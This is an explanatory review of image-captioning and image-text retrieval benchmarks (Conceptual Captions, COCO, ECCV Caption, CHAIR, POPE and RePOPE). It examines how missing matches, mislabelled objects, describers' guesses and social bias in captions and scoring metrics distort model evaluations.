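Google's 90% figure is good evidence that people find the captions acceptable, but little evidence about whether they work as reference answers for scoring models. The raters compared each caption with its own picture, and the test did not measure how often a second good caption of that picture would match the first. A rater who didn't recognize Chopra also couldn't have known whether "actor" was true.

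### Descriptions, opinions and background

*Clue* gives a better idea of what the captions contain. Alikhani and colleagues took 5,000 random image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions training data, plus 5,000 captions that five leading models had generated for 1,000 images from the Open Images dataset. Two linguistics students labelled how each caption relates to its image, after pilot studies with crowd workers had gone badly. The students' agreement was high on the 300 pairs they both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

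A caption can have several labels, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The full shares are from *Clue*.

| Label | What the caption does | Conceptual Captions | Machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | describes what the picture shows | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Subjective | gives a reaction or opinion | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Action | describes a process of which the picture is one moment | 18.8% | 11.2% |
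| Story | gives background, instructions or circumstances | 29.8% | 17.2% |
| Meta | tells when, where or how somebody took the picture | 24.6% | 58.9% |
| Irrelevant | doesn't fit the picture | 3.1% | 17.0% |

Alikhani and colleagues also trained a model to write captions of a chosen type. For one photograph, its Visible caption is "horse and rider jumping a fence", and its Meta caption adds "during a race". The Subjective caption is "the most beautiful horse in the world", and the Story caption is "horse competes in the event".

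About 35% of the dataset's captions don't have the Visible label. Three in ten give background and one in ten gives an opinion. A model can't infer much of this from the image alone, so it has to make up details to generate similar captions. Alikhani and colleagues call this "context hallucination". For example, a caption names the new general manager of a team, but the image doesn't show whether the man in the suit is the manager.

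The Meta captions are less of a problem than one might expect from their share. Most also have the Visible label, and nearly two thirds describe how the picture was taken, using terms such as "close-up" or "portrait" that a program could check.

The captions differ in kind because the alt texts come from more than 111,000 web pages, each written for its own purposes. Captions from the photo agency Getty Images mostly describe the picture and how it was made, while those from the Daily Mail mostly tell a story. Each kind may suit its own page, but when both are used as reference captions, a model has no way to predict which kind a given picture will have.

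In one of the experiments, this may have hidden a real improvement. Alikhani and colleagues compared their model, set to write Visible captions, with an otherwise similar model that lacked this control. People rated 86% of the first model's captions as good and 74% of the second's, and in direct comparisons they preferred the first model 68% of the time. Yet the models' CIDEr scores were almost equal, at 0.958 for the first and 0.964 for the second.

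Alikhani and colleagues explain that the references have the same mixture of types as the rest of the data, so a model that changes the mixture gains nothing. This explanation is only partly convincing, because they ran the comparison on images whose references had the Visible label. The result could just as well come from having one reference per image, with its own particular wording.

### Three phrases that need common sense

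A program would have a different problem checking each of Sejnova and colleagues' three examples of common sense against a picture.

A program checking captions would first have to treat "piercing eyes" as an idiom. If it took the phrase literally, it would look for something sharp and reject a caption that most people would accept. If it had learned the idiom from examples, it might associate the phrase with close-ups of pale eyes and accept it for every such portrait. More knowledge wouldn't settle whether the phrase fits, because two people can look at the same face and disagree. *Clue* would class the phrase as Subjective, along with "pretty garden", because it has no objective truth value. A benchmark could reasonably leave such phrases unmarked, or ask many people and record how their answers split.

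To check "clouds in the sky" against the picture, the program only needs to tell clouds from smoke, haze and snowy peaks. It needs common sense to compare the caption with other texts. People know that clouds are nearly always in the sky and that an overcast day has them. A word-matching score doesn't account for this, so it gives "an overcast day" no credit. SPICE would list "cloud in sky" as a separate fact and mark down a caption that mentions only clouds. Both errors penalize correct answers, and both are faults of the score, not of the caption "clouds in the sky".

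To check "powdered with sugar", the program would have to use the fact that white dust is usually sugar on a doughnut and flour on a loaf of bread. It would then be right most of the time, but it would also accept "sugar" for a cake dusted with flour or cornstarch. Without that fact, it would have to reject the caption or give no verdict, even when the caption is true. A better scoring method can make the guess more accurate, but only someone who was there could confirm it.

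The caption "actor on the red carpet" requires knowing what a particular woman does for a living, which general knowledge of the world doesn't provide. The students who labelled captions for *Clue* had instructions to treat "she is an actress and model" as background. Whether a test should require outside knowledge depends on its aim, and some later tests require it on purpose. In Conceptual Captions, this requirement is a by-product of how the program handles names.

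### Data for training

Much of this criticism judges Conceptual Captions as a test, but Google built it mainly to give captioning models a large and varied set of examples to learn from. A few odd captions do little harm for that purpose. The criticism is still partly fair, because Sharma and Soricut launched a public competition alongside the data that used Conceptual Captions as the test.

Conceptual Captions did well as training data. Sharma and colleagues trained the same models on either COCO or Conceptual Captions, then used them to caption 1,000 Flickr30k photographs that were in neither training set. Three raters judged each caption. The table shows the share of captions that at least two raters marked GOOD, along with CIDEr on the same photographs.

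| Model | Trained on | Rated GOOD | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | COCO | 27.6% | 0.356 |
| Recurrent network | Conceptual Captions | 41.8% | 0.275 |
| Transformer | COCO | 36.2% | 0.359 |
| Transformer | Conceptual Captions | 50.6% | 0.227 |

The raters preferred the models trained on Conceptual Captions by about 14 points, regardless of network type. Some of this advantage may come from the dataset's size, since Conceptual Captions has more than twenty times as many images as COCO, but the web captions were evidently good enough to learn from.

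Unlike the raters, CIDEr ranked both COCO-trained models first on Flickr30k, and it gave its lowest score to the model the raters liked best. Sharma and colleagues note that such scores are good at detecting whether a model was trained on the same kind of data as the test. On the Conceptual Captions test, the Transformer scored 1.676 after training on Conceptual Captions and 0.190 after training on COCO. On COCO's test, the same two models scored 0.345 and 1.032, respectively. The COCO models probably led on Flickr30k because its reference captions resemble COCO's.

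Google's next dataset was even less like an answer key. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) observed in *Conceptual 12M* that researchers were increasingly using Conceptual Captions for pre-training, the broad training a model gets before it learns a particular task. They considered the original filters too strict for this and relaxed them to collect 12.4 million pairs (CC12M). The new filters accept alt text of up to 256 words, no longer require a preposition, and ignore capitalization, but they still check that some word matches an image label. The dataset keeps most names but replaces people's names with a placeholder to protect their privacy.

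The captions became less accurate, as expected. Two annotators rated 100 of them from 1 to 5, and 76.6% scored at least 4. Changpinyo and colleagues compare this with 90.3% for the older dataset, though the two checks used different scales and very different sample sizes. But the new captions cover a much wider range of concepts. "Sumo" appears once in the older training data and 661 times in CC12M, and "mangosteen" goes from 0 to 212.

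The trade made CC12M better for pre-training. Changpinyo and colleagues pre-trained one model on CC12M and another on the original Conceptual Captions, trained both further on COCO, and tested them on nocaps, which includes many objects that COCO lacks. The CC12M model had a CIDEr score of 87.4, compared with 73.2 for the other model and 54.7 for one with no pre-training.

Changpinyo and colleagues also tested a CC12M model on the validation portion of the original Conceptual Captions. It scored 39.3 on CIDEr, and 105.4 after further training on the original captions. They attribute the gap to the way the older program processed its text, especially hypernymization. A model that has learned to name a city or a make of car gets no credit for it where the reference has only a general word or nothing. The further training may also have taught the model something about the pictures.

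## Correct answers missing from COCO, and the tests marked with them

An accurate, well-written caption can still cause scoring errors if a test accepts it for only one image. COCO records only which photograph each worker was describing, so retrieval tests count a caption as correct for that photograph and wrong for the other 4,999 in the usual test set. A correct match counted as wrong is a false negative. False negatives also make it harder for a program to judge meaning, though Sejnova and colleagues don't include them among their four complaints.

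COCO has many false negatives because many of its scenes are similar. Its makers searched for the same 80 kinds of object, so the collection is full of tennis players, pizzas and giraffes. "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet" fits many of the tennis photographs. The workers who wrote the captions were not told to distinguish their photograph from others, so this caption is fine as a description. Such captions became a problem only when researchers began using them to identify single photographs.

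### A correct result marked wrong

Recall@K, the usual score for retrieval tests, counts a search as a success only if a match listed in the dataset is among the first K results. COCO's usual test has 5,000 photographs and about 25,000 captions. *ELIP* (2025), a paper on image search, still treats this test as a standard benchmark, with K set to 1, 5 and 10.

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, print four COCO photographs of baseball games and challenge the reader to match them to these captions:

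1. "A baseball player swinging a bat at a ball."
2. "A baseball player is getting ready to hit a ball."
3. "A baseball player standing next to home plate holding a bat."
4. "A group of baseball players at the pitch."

They consider all 16 pairings of the four photographs and four captions plausible, but COCO lists only four, and the test counts the other 12 as wrong. If each photograph has the same number as its caption, and a model's first results for captions 1 to 4 are photographs 2, 2, 3 and 1, only the second and third searches count as successes, so Recall@1 is 50%. Accepting all 16 pairings would raise it to 100%.

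A larger K makes the test more lenient. If the model's second results for captions 1 and 4 are the listed photographs, Recall@2 is 100%. But it would also be 100% if the first result for caption 1 had been a photograph of a pizza, because Recall@K depends only on whether the listed photograph is among the first K results.

*Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (Stone, Soltau and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) measured how often a photograph marked wrong in COCO actually suits the caption. The team's model had a Recall@1 of 56.3% when searching for COCO photographs, which was lower than they expected. They took 500 random failures and asked three people whether each retrieved photograph suited the caption. For 70.2% of the failures, at least two of the three thought it did. If the sample is typical, the model's first result was acceptable in about 87% of searches.

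### Finding the missing matches

Checking every caption against every photograph in the test set would mean judging 125 million pairs. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, used models to select the most likely pairs and paid people to check them. They sampled 1,333 captions and 1,261 photographs from the test set as queries, and took the top five results for each query from each of five matching models: PVSE, VSRN, PCME, ViLT and CLIP. Removing duplicates left about 46,000 pairs.

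Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 43,200 of these pairs, choosing between "100% YES", "Partially YES", "Mostly NO" and "100% NO". Each batch of twenty included one original COCO pair and one random mismatch, and the researchers inspected the batch by hand if the worker got either wrong. They counted both kinds of "yes" as a match, which gave 21,995 matches, and then added some from an earlier dataset. They dropped a few useless captions, such as "There is no image here to provide a caption for."

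The resulting dataset, ECCV Caption, lists an average of 8.5 correct photographs per caption, compared with one in COCO, and 17.9 correct captions per photograph, compared with five in COCO.

These totals depend heavily on the "Partially YES" answers. The instructions' example of a partial match is a caption about one gray horse paired with a picture of two horses, one of them white. Workers fully accepted 54.4% of VSRN's first results and partly accepted another 31.6%. VSRN's average Recall@1 on COCO is 46.7%, so the original labels appear to understate its accuracy greatly if partial matches count and only somewhat if they don't.

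*Crisscrossed Captions* (CxC), by Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), is one of two earlier attempts to add the missing matches. The researchers used software to find photographs with similar captions, and captions with similar photographs. People rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5. For pairs that rated highly, the researchers put the caption of one photograph with the other photograph and had five people rate the new combination. An average of 3 or more counts as a match. CxC has ratings for 267,095 pairs, but many of these compare two captions or two photographs, and it adds relatively few new matches between captions and photographs.

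Plausible Match, from the 2021 paper by Chun and colleagues, needs no new human judgments because COCO's makers already labelled which of 80 kinds of object are in each photograph. In the strictest version, a caption matches any photograph with exactly the same set of objects as the one it was written for. Looser versions allow one or two differences. This can produce wrong matches because different scenes can contain the same objects, such as a dog asleep under a chair and a dog standing on one. *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022) uses Plausible Match but cautions that shared objects may not always make a valid match.

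Chun and colleagues compared the original dataset and both repairs with the matches their own workers had accepted. In this table, precision is the share of a dataset's matches that the workers accepted, and recall is the share of the accepted matches that the dataset includes.

| Matches from | Captions for a photograph: precision | Recall | Photographs for a caption: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
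| COCO | 96.9% | 21.1% | 96.4% | 13.8% |
| CxC | 95.5% | 23.0% | 93.2% | 16.1% |
| Plausible Match (strictest) | 65.3% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 61.8% |

Nearly all the matches COCO lists are correct, but it lists only a small fraction of the correct matches. CxC adds few of the missing ones. Plausible Match finds most of the missing matches, but also marks many wrong pairs as correct.

### When missing matches change the ranking

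Missing matches lower every model's score, but this alone doesn't make comparisons unfair. Suppose model A ranks the listed photograph first in 50 of 100 searches and model B does so in 45. If people would also accept 30 of each model's other first results, A still leads, 80 to 75. If they would accept 25 more from A and 35 more from B, B leads 80 to 75. The ranking changes only if the trailing model returns more unlisted matches.

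With the extra matches from Parekh and colleagues, Recall@K rose by one to three points for every model they tested, but the order by Recall@1 stayed the same except that a tie was broken. ECCV Caption changed the ranking considerably more. Chun and colleagues scored 25 models and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Ranking compared with COCO's Recall@1 | Kendall's τ |
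|---|---|
| CxC, Recall@1 | 1.00 |
| ECCV Caption, Recall@1 | 0.65 |
| Plausible Match, R-Precision | 0.45 |
| ECCV Caption, mAP@R | 0.39 |

R-Precision is the share of the first R results that are correct, where R is the number of correct matches for that search. The other new score, mAP@R, also looks at the first R results but gives more credit for correct results near the top:

AP@R = (1/R) × Σ (share of the first i results that are correct)

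The sum runs over each position i, up to R, that has a correct result, and mAP@R is the average AP@R over all searches. Suppose a caption has eight correct photographs. If only the first of the top eight results is right, AP@R is 12.5% and Recall@1 is 100%. If only the first is wrong, AP@R is 66% and Recall@1 is 0%. In 231 of 320 judgments, people comparing lists of these two kinds preferred the one with only the first result wrong.

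Much of the reordering comes from changing the score from Recall@1 to mAP@R. When both datasets are scored by Recall@1, τ is 0.65, so about 83% of pairs of models keep their order. When ECCV Caption is scored by mAP@R instead, τ is 0.39, and about 70% of pairs do. The model BLIP ranks first by Recall@1 on both datasets but sixth by mAP@R. That drop doesn't show that COCO's labels were unfair to BLIP's rivals, because finding one good match and finding all of them are different abilities.

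Model rankings can also change when the metric stays the same. On Recall@1, the largest CLIP model leads PCME by 46.4% to 38.0% on COCO but trails it by 72.2% to 74.8% on ECCV Caption. The new labels probably account for much of this reversal, though ECCV Caption also uses a smaller sample of searches.

The choice of models could also have affected the result, since people could only accept pairs that one of the five models had proposed. Chun and colleagues tested this by scoring all five on caption searches, using the matches from one model at a time. Each model had the highest R-Precision on its own proposals. CLIP, for example, ranked first with 39.6% on the matches it had proposed, but last with 32.1% on the combined set.

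They found that combining more proposers reduced this bias, but the combined set may still favour some kinds of model. PVSE, VSRN and PCME all learned to match captions and images from COCO alone, and their results are more similar to each other's than to ViLT's or CLIP's. VSRN and the version of PCME used as a proposer finished second and third of the 25 models by mAP@R, but the CLIP model used as a proposer came 23rd.

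The tests meant to correct for COCO's missing answers also rank models differently from each other. The τ between Plausible Match's ranking and ECCV Caption's mAP@R ranking is only 0.20, lower than either has with COCO's original ranking. So although COCO's labels are incomplete, the correct order of the models is still unclear.

### More detailed captions

Researchers can also rewrite the captions so that each one fits fewer photographs, instead of adding matches. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Cross-modal Image-text Retrieval* (2023) counted a caption as needing more detail if CLIP didn't rank the right photograph first, and more than half of the captions failed this test. That share overstates how many captions are too vague to the extent that CLIP also fails on captions that are specific enough.

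*Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on the original and the more detailed captions. Most scores rose a little with the detailed captions. For instance, ALIGN's Recall@1 when searching for photographs rose from 22.9% to 25.6%. The models' ranking did not change in either direction of search. But the rewriting was modest, lengthening the average caption from 10.6 words to only 11.5.

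Much longer descriptions can separate models that score similarly on COCO. Stone and colleagues also tested their model on DOCCI, a set of photographs with human-written descriptions of about 136 words each. Their model's Recall@1 was three points below that of a model called TIPS on COCO (56.3% against 59.4%), but far above it on DOCCI (94.5% against 58.8%). Matches missing from COCO may explain part of this reversal, but so may DOCCI's different photographs, its longer texts, and the model's training on long captions.

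### Testing captions for things that aren't there

Researchers can also use retrieval to score a captioning model. They search with the generated caption and check whether the search returns the photograph that the model was describing. "A man playing tennis on a court" will often fail this test because it is underspecified, meaning that many images fit it. That is a fair result if the aim is to measure detail, but a false caption can fail in the same way, so the score doesn't distinguish a vague caption from a wrong one.

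Researchers more often use COCO's object labels to test for hallucination, which is when a model mentions things that aren't in the image.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score called CHAIR. A program uses a list of synonyms to find every word in a generated caption that refers to one of COCO's 80 kinds of object. The program counts an object as hallucinated if it is in neither the photograph's labels nor its reference captions. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

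One model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Its CIDEr score was 0.87, while another model's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54. In several cases, training a model to maximise CIDEr also made it hallucinate more. For the TopDown model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while CHAIRs rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

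Rohrbach and colleagues use both labels and captions because each omits some objects. COCO has a label for "dining table" but not for a coffee table, which people also call a table. Captions often omit objects that the labels include. Using either source alone made the models appear to hallucinate more than they did. Even together, the two sources cover only 80 kinds of object, so CHAIR would not count an invented rainbow as a hallucination.

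CHAIR scores also depend on how the researcher words the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second request roughly doubled LLaVA's CHAIRs, from 32.7% to 62.7%, as its average answer grew from 64 words to 91. By CHAIRi, LLaVA was slightly better than MultiModal-GPT with the first wording and slightly worse with the second. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

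Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid this problem by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each, three on objects that COCO's labels list and three on objects they don't. POPE chooses the absent objects at random, by how common they are in the dataset ("popular"), or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the photograph ("adversarial"). A model that associates forks with plates is more likely to fail the adversarial questions.

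POPE depends on the object labels being right. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on each answer.

| COCO's answer | Questions | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | same in all three versions | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong "yes" answers included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" answers tended to involve objects that are easy to miss, such as people in the background. Other cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". Settling that requires a clearer definition of the category, whereas better checking could have caught the scooter error.

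Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that it says "yes" to). The table gives F1 averaged over the three versions, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Said "yes" on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
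|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

Sixteen of the 17 scores rose, but by very different amounts. Many more labels were wrongly "yes" than wrongly "no", so POPE penalized cautious models for correctly saying "no". In the original test, "yes" is the right answer to half the questions. After the corrections, it is right for about 43%, close to how often InternVL2.5-78B had said "yes". The original scores were also within five points of each other, so even small corrections could move a model several places in the ranking.

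In other comparisons, the corrected labels change the scores but not which method is most accurate. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a model needs a closer look at part of an image. On POPE, 234 of its answers after a single look counted as wrong. RePOPE's labels make 137 of these correct and remove 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors. SpecLook was the most accurate method in the comparison with either set of labels. On the adversarial questions, its lead over the earlier method SpecEyes grew from 1.3 points to between 1.6 and 1.8 with the corrected labels.

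## Who is described and how: social bias in captions and scores

Correcting every object label in COCO would leave about twice as many men as women in its photographs, and describers would still mention race for some people far more often than for others. Sejnova and colleagues call the captions biased without specifying how, but at least three kinds of bias could affect a test:

- Some people and scenes appear in the collection much more often than others.
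- Describers regularly mention some visible things and leave out others, which researchers call reporting bias.
- Describers state things that the picture doesn't show, such as a stranger's job.

Wrongly guessing a person's job makes that one caption inaccurate, but a dataset can have both an uneven selection of pictures and reporting bias even if every caption is accurate.

### What describers leave out

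*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared COCO's captions with its object labels. The captions mentioned the kind of object they left out most often only about half the times it appeared. Many of the unmentioned objects were small, but people also leave things out because they are typical. For example, people will call a motor scooter yellow but rarely describe bananas that way.

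Misra and colleagues split the chance that somebody mentions a thing into parts:

P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent)

Suppose a network gives a 95% probability that the bananas in an image are yellow, people mention the colour of yellow bananas 10% of the time, and nobody writes "yellow" when nothing in the image is yellow. The probability that the caption contains "yellow" is then 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. An ordinary classifier trained on captions would learn only this combined probability and treat the bananas as probably not yellow.

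The team trained a network, using only images and captions, to estimate separately whether something is in a picture and whether people would mention it. They evaluated it with mean average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking pictures that contain a thing above pictures that don't. Against COCO's object labels, the estimates of what was present scored 66.8, compared with 63.7 for a similar network without the split. But when the target was the words in the captions, the estimates of what people would mention scored 36.3, and the estimates of what was present scored 35.1. A reference-based score therefore rewards matching the captions, which is a slightly different skill from recognizing what is in the picture.

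Reporting bias becomes social bias when what people mention depends on who is in the picture. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, Van Miltenburg (2016) sorted the 697 Flickr30K pictures whose descriptions contain the word "baby" and counted those where at least one of the five describers mentioned ethnicity or skin colour.

| Babies | Pictures | Pictures with a mention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
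| White | 504 | 5 | 1% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11% |

The counts are tiny, and those for Asian babies include descriptions that mention only the mother's ethnicity. Still, describers seem to have treated white as the default. An editor checking one description at a time would find nothing to correct, since "Asian baby" and "baby" are both true.

### What describers guess

One Flickr30K photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. Only one of the five describers limited the caption to these details. Another wrote, "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and the other three also added a workplace relationship or a topic of conversation. Van Miltenburg found similar guesses about ethnicity, events, people's goals, family ties and occupations. For example, describers assumed that older people with children were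 their parents and that a man in a workshop was a graphics designer.

These examples come from browsing a subset of the pictures, so they show that people guess but not how often they do. They also come from Flickr30K, not COCO. But COCO's instructions forbid guessing only about the past or future, not about jobs or family ties, so its captions probably have the same problem.

More describers wouldn't necessarily help. If they disagree about who is the boss, the references at least show that this is uncertain. Van Miltenburg worries more about cases where they agree, because a widely shared stereotype makes the data consistently wrong.

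### Who is in the pictures

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, audited the validation portion of COCO's 2014 release. For each person who filled at least 5,500 pixels, three online workers judged gender and skin tone, using the six-step Fitzpatrick scale for skin tone. Steps 1 to 3 count as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker.

Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, did much the same for Conceptual Captions, adding labels for age, ethnicity, emotion and activity. A program detected the people, the researchers removed bad detections by hand, and three workers labelled each person. The audit covers 18,889 images, including all the usable validation images with people and a random sample from the training data.

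| | COCO | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 28,315 | 35,347 |
| Men | 47.4% | 63.6% |
| Women | 23.7% | 35.1% |
| Lighter skin | 61.0% | 79.7% |
| Darker skin | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| Men for each woman | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lighter-skinned people for each darker-skinned person | 7.5 | 5.1 |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than COCO, because its gap between men and women is 28.5 points, compared with 23.7 in COCO, and its gap in skin tone is 64.0 points, compared with 52.9. But nearly 30% of the people in the COCO audit have no clear gender label, compared with about 1% in Conceptual Captions. Unlabelled people lower the percentages of both men and women, which narrows the gap between them. The ratios in the last two rows avoid this problem, and by that measure COCO is more unbalanced.

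Only 226 of the 15,762 COCO images, or 1.4%, count as pictures of a darker-skinned woman. In the Conceptual Captions sample, workers labelled 13,651 people as white men and 823 as Black women. The women are more often posing (43%, compared with 21% of the men) and less often doing sports (5%, compared with 27%).

All these labels record how strangers perceive a person, and they offer only two genders. In Conceptual Captions, workers agreed closely on gender (a kappa of 0.89), moderately on whether skin was lighter or darker (0.59), and poorly on the six-step skin tone scale (0.24).

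An average score can hide poor performance on a small group. About 7% of the audited COCO images show mainly darker-skinned people. If a model scored 20 points lower on those images than on the rest, the gap would lower its overall score by only 1.4 points. Reporting each group's score separately would expose the difference without any change to the captions, although the scores for small groups would be less certain.

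### How COCO's captions differ by skin tone

Zhao and colleagues also searched COCO's training captions for racial terms. They estimate that caption writers used one for 0.03% of people who appear white and 0.54% of people who appear Black, an 18-fold difference. The estimate assumes that the training images have the same mix of people as the audited ones. The captions also contain 1,691 instances of profane language, including racial slurs.

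Some captions seem to specify a person's gender without enough visible evidence. Earlier researchers had labelled COCO images as showing a man or a woman based on the gender words in their captions. Zhao and colleagues' annotations didn't support a single gender for 32% of the 5,413 images labelled this way, for instance because the person was too small or there were several people of different genders. The two methods gave opposite genders for only 1.4% of the images.

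Captions of different groups could differ simply because the scenes do. To control for this, the researchers masked the people in each image, paired each image of a darker-skinned person with one of a lighter-skinned person that had a similar background, and kept the closest 40% of pairs. They then trained classifiers to tell from the captions which group was pictured. An AUC of 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. On human captions, the classifiers scored 68.9 when they used a numerical summary of the whole sentence, with racial terms left in, and 61.8 when they used only common words, with those terms removed. A classifier trained on the masked images did no better than chance.

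People therefore appear to describe similar scenes somewhat differently depending on skin tone. The matching did not control for what the hidden people were wearing or doing, which may explain part of the difference.

Scores also differed slightly. Four of six captioning models scored two to three CIDEr points higher on images of lighter-skinned people, and BLEU showed a similar gap. SPICE, which doesn't count word sequences, showed no gap. The models may have identified the contents of all the images equally well but worded their captions of lighter-skinned people more like the reference captions.

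### How a guess earns marks

Suppose a photograph shows somebody in medical scrubs from behind, beside a patient's bed. The only reference is "a nurse is talking to her patient in a hospital room". Two models caption it:

- "A nurse is standing by her patient in a hospital room."
- "A person is standing by a patient in a hospital room."

The captions differ only in the words "nurse" and "her", neither of which the picture supports. The caption with these words matches nine of its eleven words and seven of its ten two-word sequences, for a BLEU-2 of √(9/11 × 7/10), or 0.76. The cautious caption matches seven words and four sequences, for a BLEU-2 of √(7/11 × 4/10), or 0.50. CIDEr-D would probably widen the gap, because "nurse" is rarer than "person" and so has more weight.

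The guess would score the same if the person were a male doctor. If another describer had written "a person", BLEU would give the cautious caption credit for the match. But if all five describers guessed "nurse", the extra references would leave the cautious model with a lower score under either metric.

Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* that word matching does not itself favor either gender. They collected 92,049 images of men and women in various professions, doing various activities or with various objects. Each image had a reference caption with the correct gender and two candidate captions, one with the correct gender and one with the wrong gender. BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE always scored the correct candidate higher. With "a photo of a woman who is a doctor" as the reference, CIDEr gave "a woman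 who is a doctor" 0.61 and "a man who is a doctor" 0.33.

The design makes this result almost automatic, because the correct candidate repeats the reference's gender word. If the reference had the wrong gender, the wrong caption would score higher for the same reason. The error in the nurse example therefore comes from the reference and carries over into the score.

### Scores with biases of their own

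CLIPScore needs no reference captions, so a describer's guess in one can't affect the score. But it relies on CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. Qiu and colleagues measured how often CLIPScore preferred the caption with the right gender, separately for images of men and of women. The two rates differed significantly, which they counted as bias, for 55% of the 179 professions, activities and objects. CLIPScore was more often right about women for "necklace" and "makeup artist", and about men for "miner" and "basketball".

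The researchers then corrected wrong uses of "man" and "woman" in captions from one model, FIBER, to see whether the scores would change. On COCO images, CIDEr rose from 132.2 to 147.0 after the corrections, while CLIPScore went from 76.3 to 76.2. Training FIBER to maximise CLIPScore also raised its rate of gender errors from 6.3% to 6.8% on the team's own images. The rise on COCO, from 1.4% to 1.6%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

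As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose adding CLIPScore and CIDEr. The sum was not biased on any of the concepts and agreed better with human grades on Flickr8k than either score alone. However, they tested it with references that always had the correct gender. For a photograph like the one of the person in scrubs, adding CIDEr would make the score depend on the describer's guess again.

Scores for generated images have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examines reward models, which developers use to grade images and to tune image generators. When images differed mainly in race or gender presentation, each reward model consistently gave higher scores to certain groups. Adjusting images to score higher on two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, made subjects of various races end up looking white. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026)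 traces a preference for attractive faces to the human comparisons used to train such models.

A large vision-language model can act as the judge instead, but agreement among such models can be misleading. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three judge models compared pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed particular values. The models agreed with each other more than people did (a kappa of 0.55 versus 0.30), but the best model reached only 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two at most 0.14. In 30 of the 60 pairs, most people called the images about the same, whereas most models did so in five. When the human majority picked an image, the models usually picked the same one.

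Judges may also lack the knowledge that a question requires. *CuRe* (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how well generated images represented objects from different cultures. The model showed promise but needed real images as references to be reliable, and it invented cultural details, often about regions in the Global South. Switching to CLIP may not solve this, since choosing images by CLIP similarity didn't avoid stereotyped ones either in *When the Judge Acts* (2026).

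### Do models exaggerate what people write?

A captioning model can also strengthen the associations in its training captions, which researchers call bias amplification. For *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) devised a measure called LIC, short for Leakage for Image Captioning. It works in four steps:

1. Replace gender words in the captions, such as "woman" and "his", with a neutral marker.
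2. Train a classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the photograph shows a man or a woman.
3. Test it on other captions. A correct prediction earns the classifier's confidence in it, a wrong one earns zero, and the score is the average.
4. Do this for the model's captions and for human captions of the same images, then subtract:

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

LIC_M is the score on the model's captions and LIC_D is the score on human ones. If a classifier is right about two of four captions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, its score is 1.6/4, or 40 on a scale of 100. If the captions contained no clues, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, for a score of 25.

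Hirota and colleagues tested nine models on COCO, using gender labels from Zhao and colleagues' audit and equal numbers of men and women. All nine had a positive LIC. Four of them show how it relates to outright gender errors:

| Model | LIC_M | LIC_D | LIC | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 | 14.3% |
| OSCAR | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 | 1.4% |
| NIC+ | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 | 12.9% |
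| NIC+Equalizer | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 | 7.7% |

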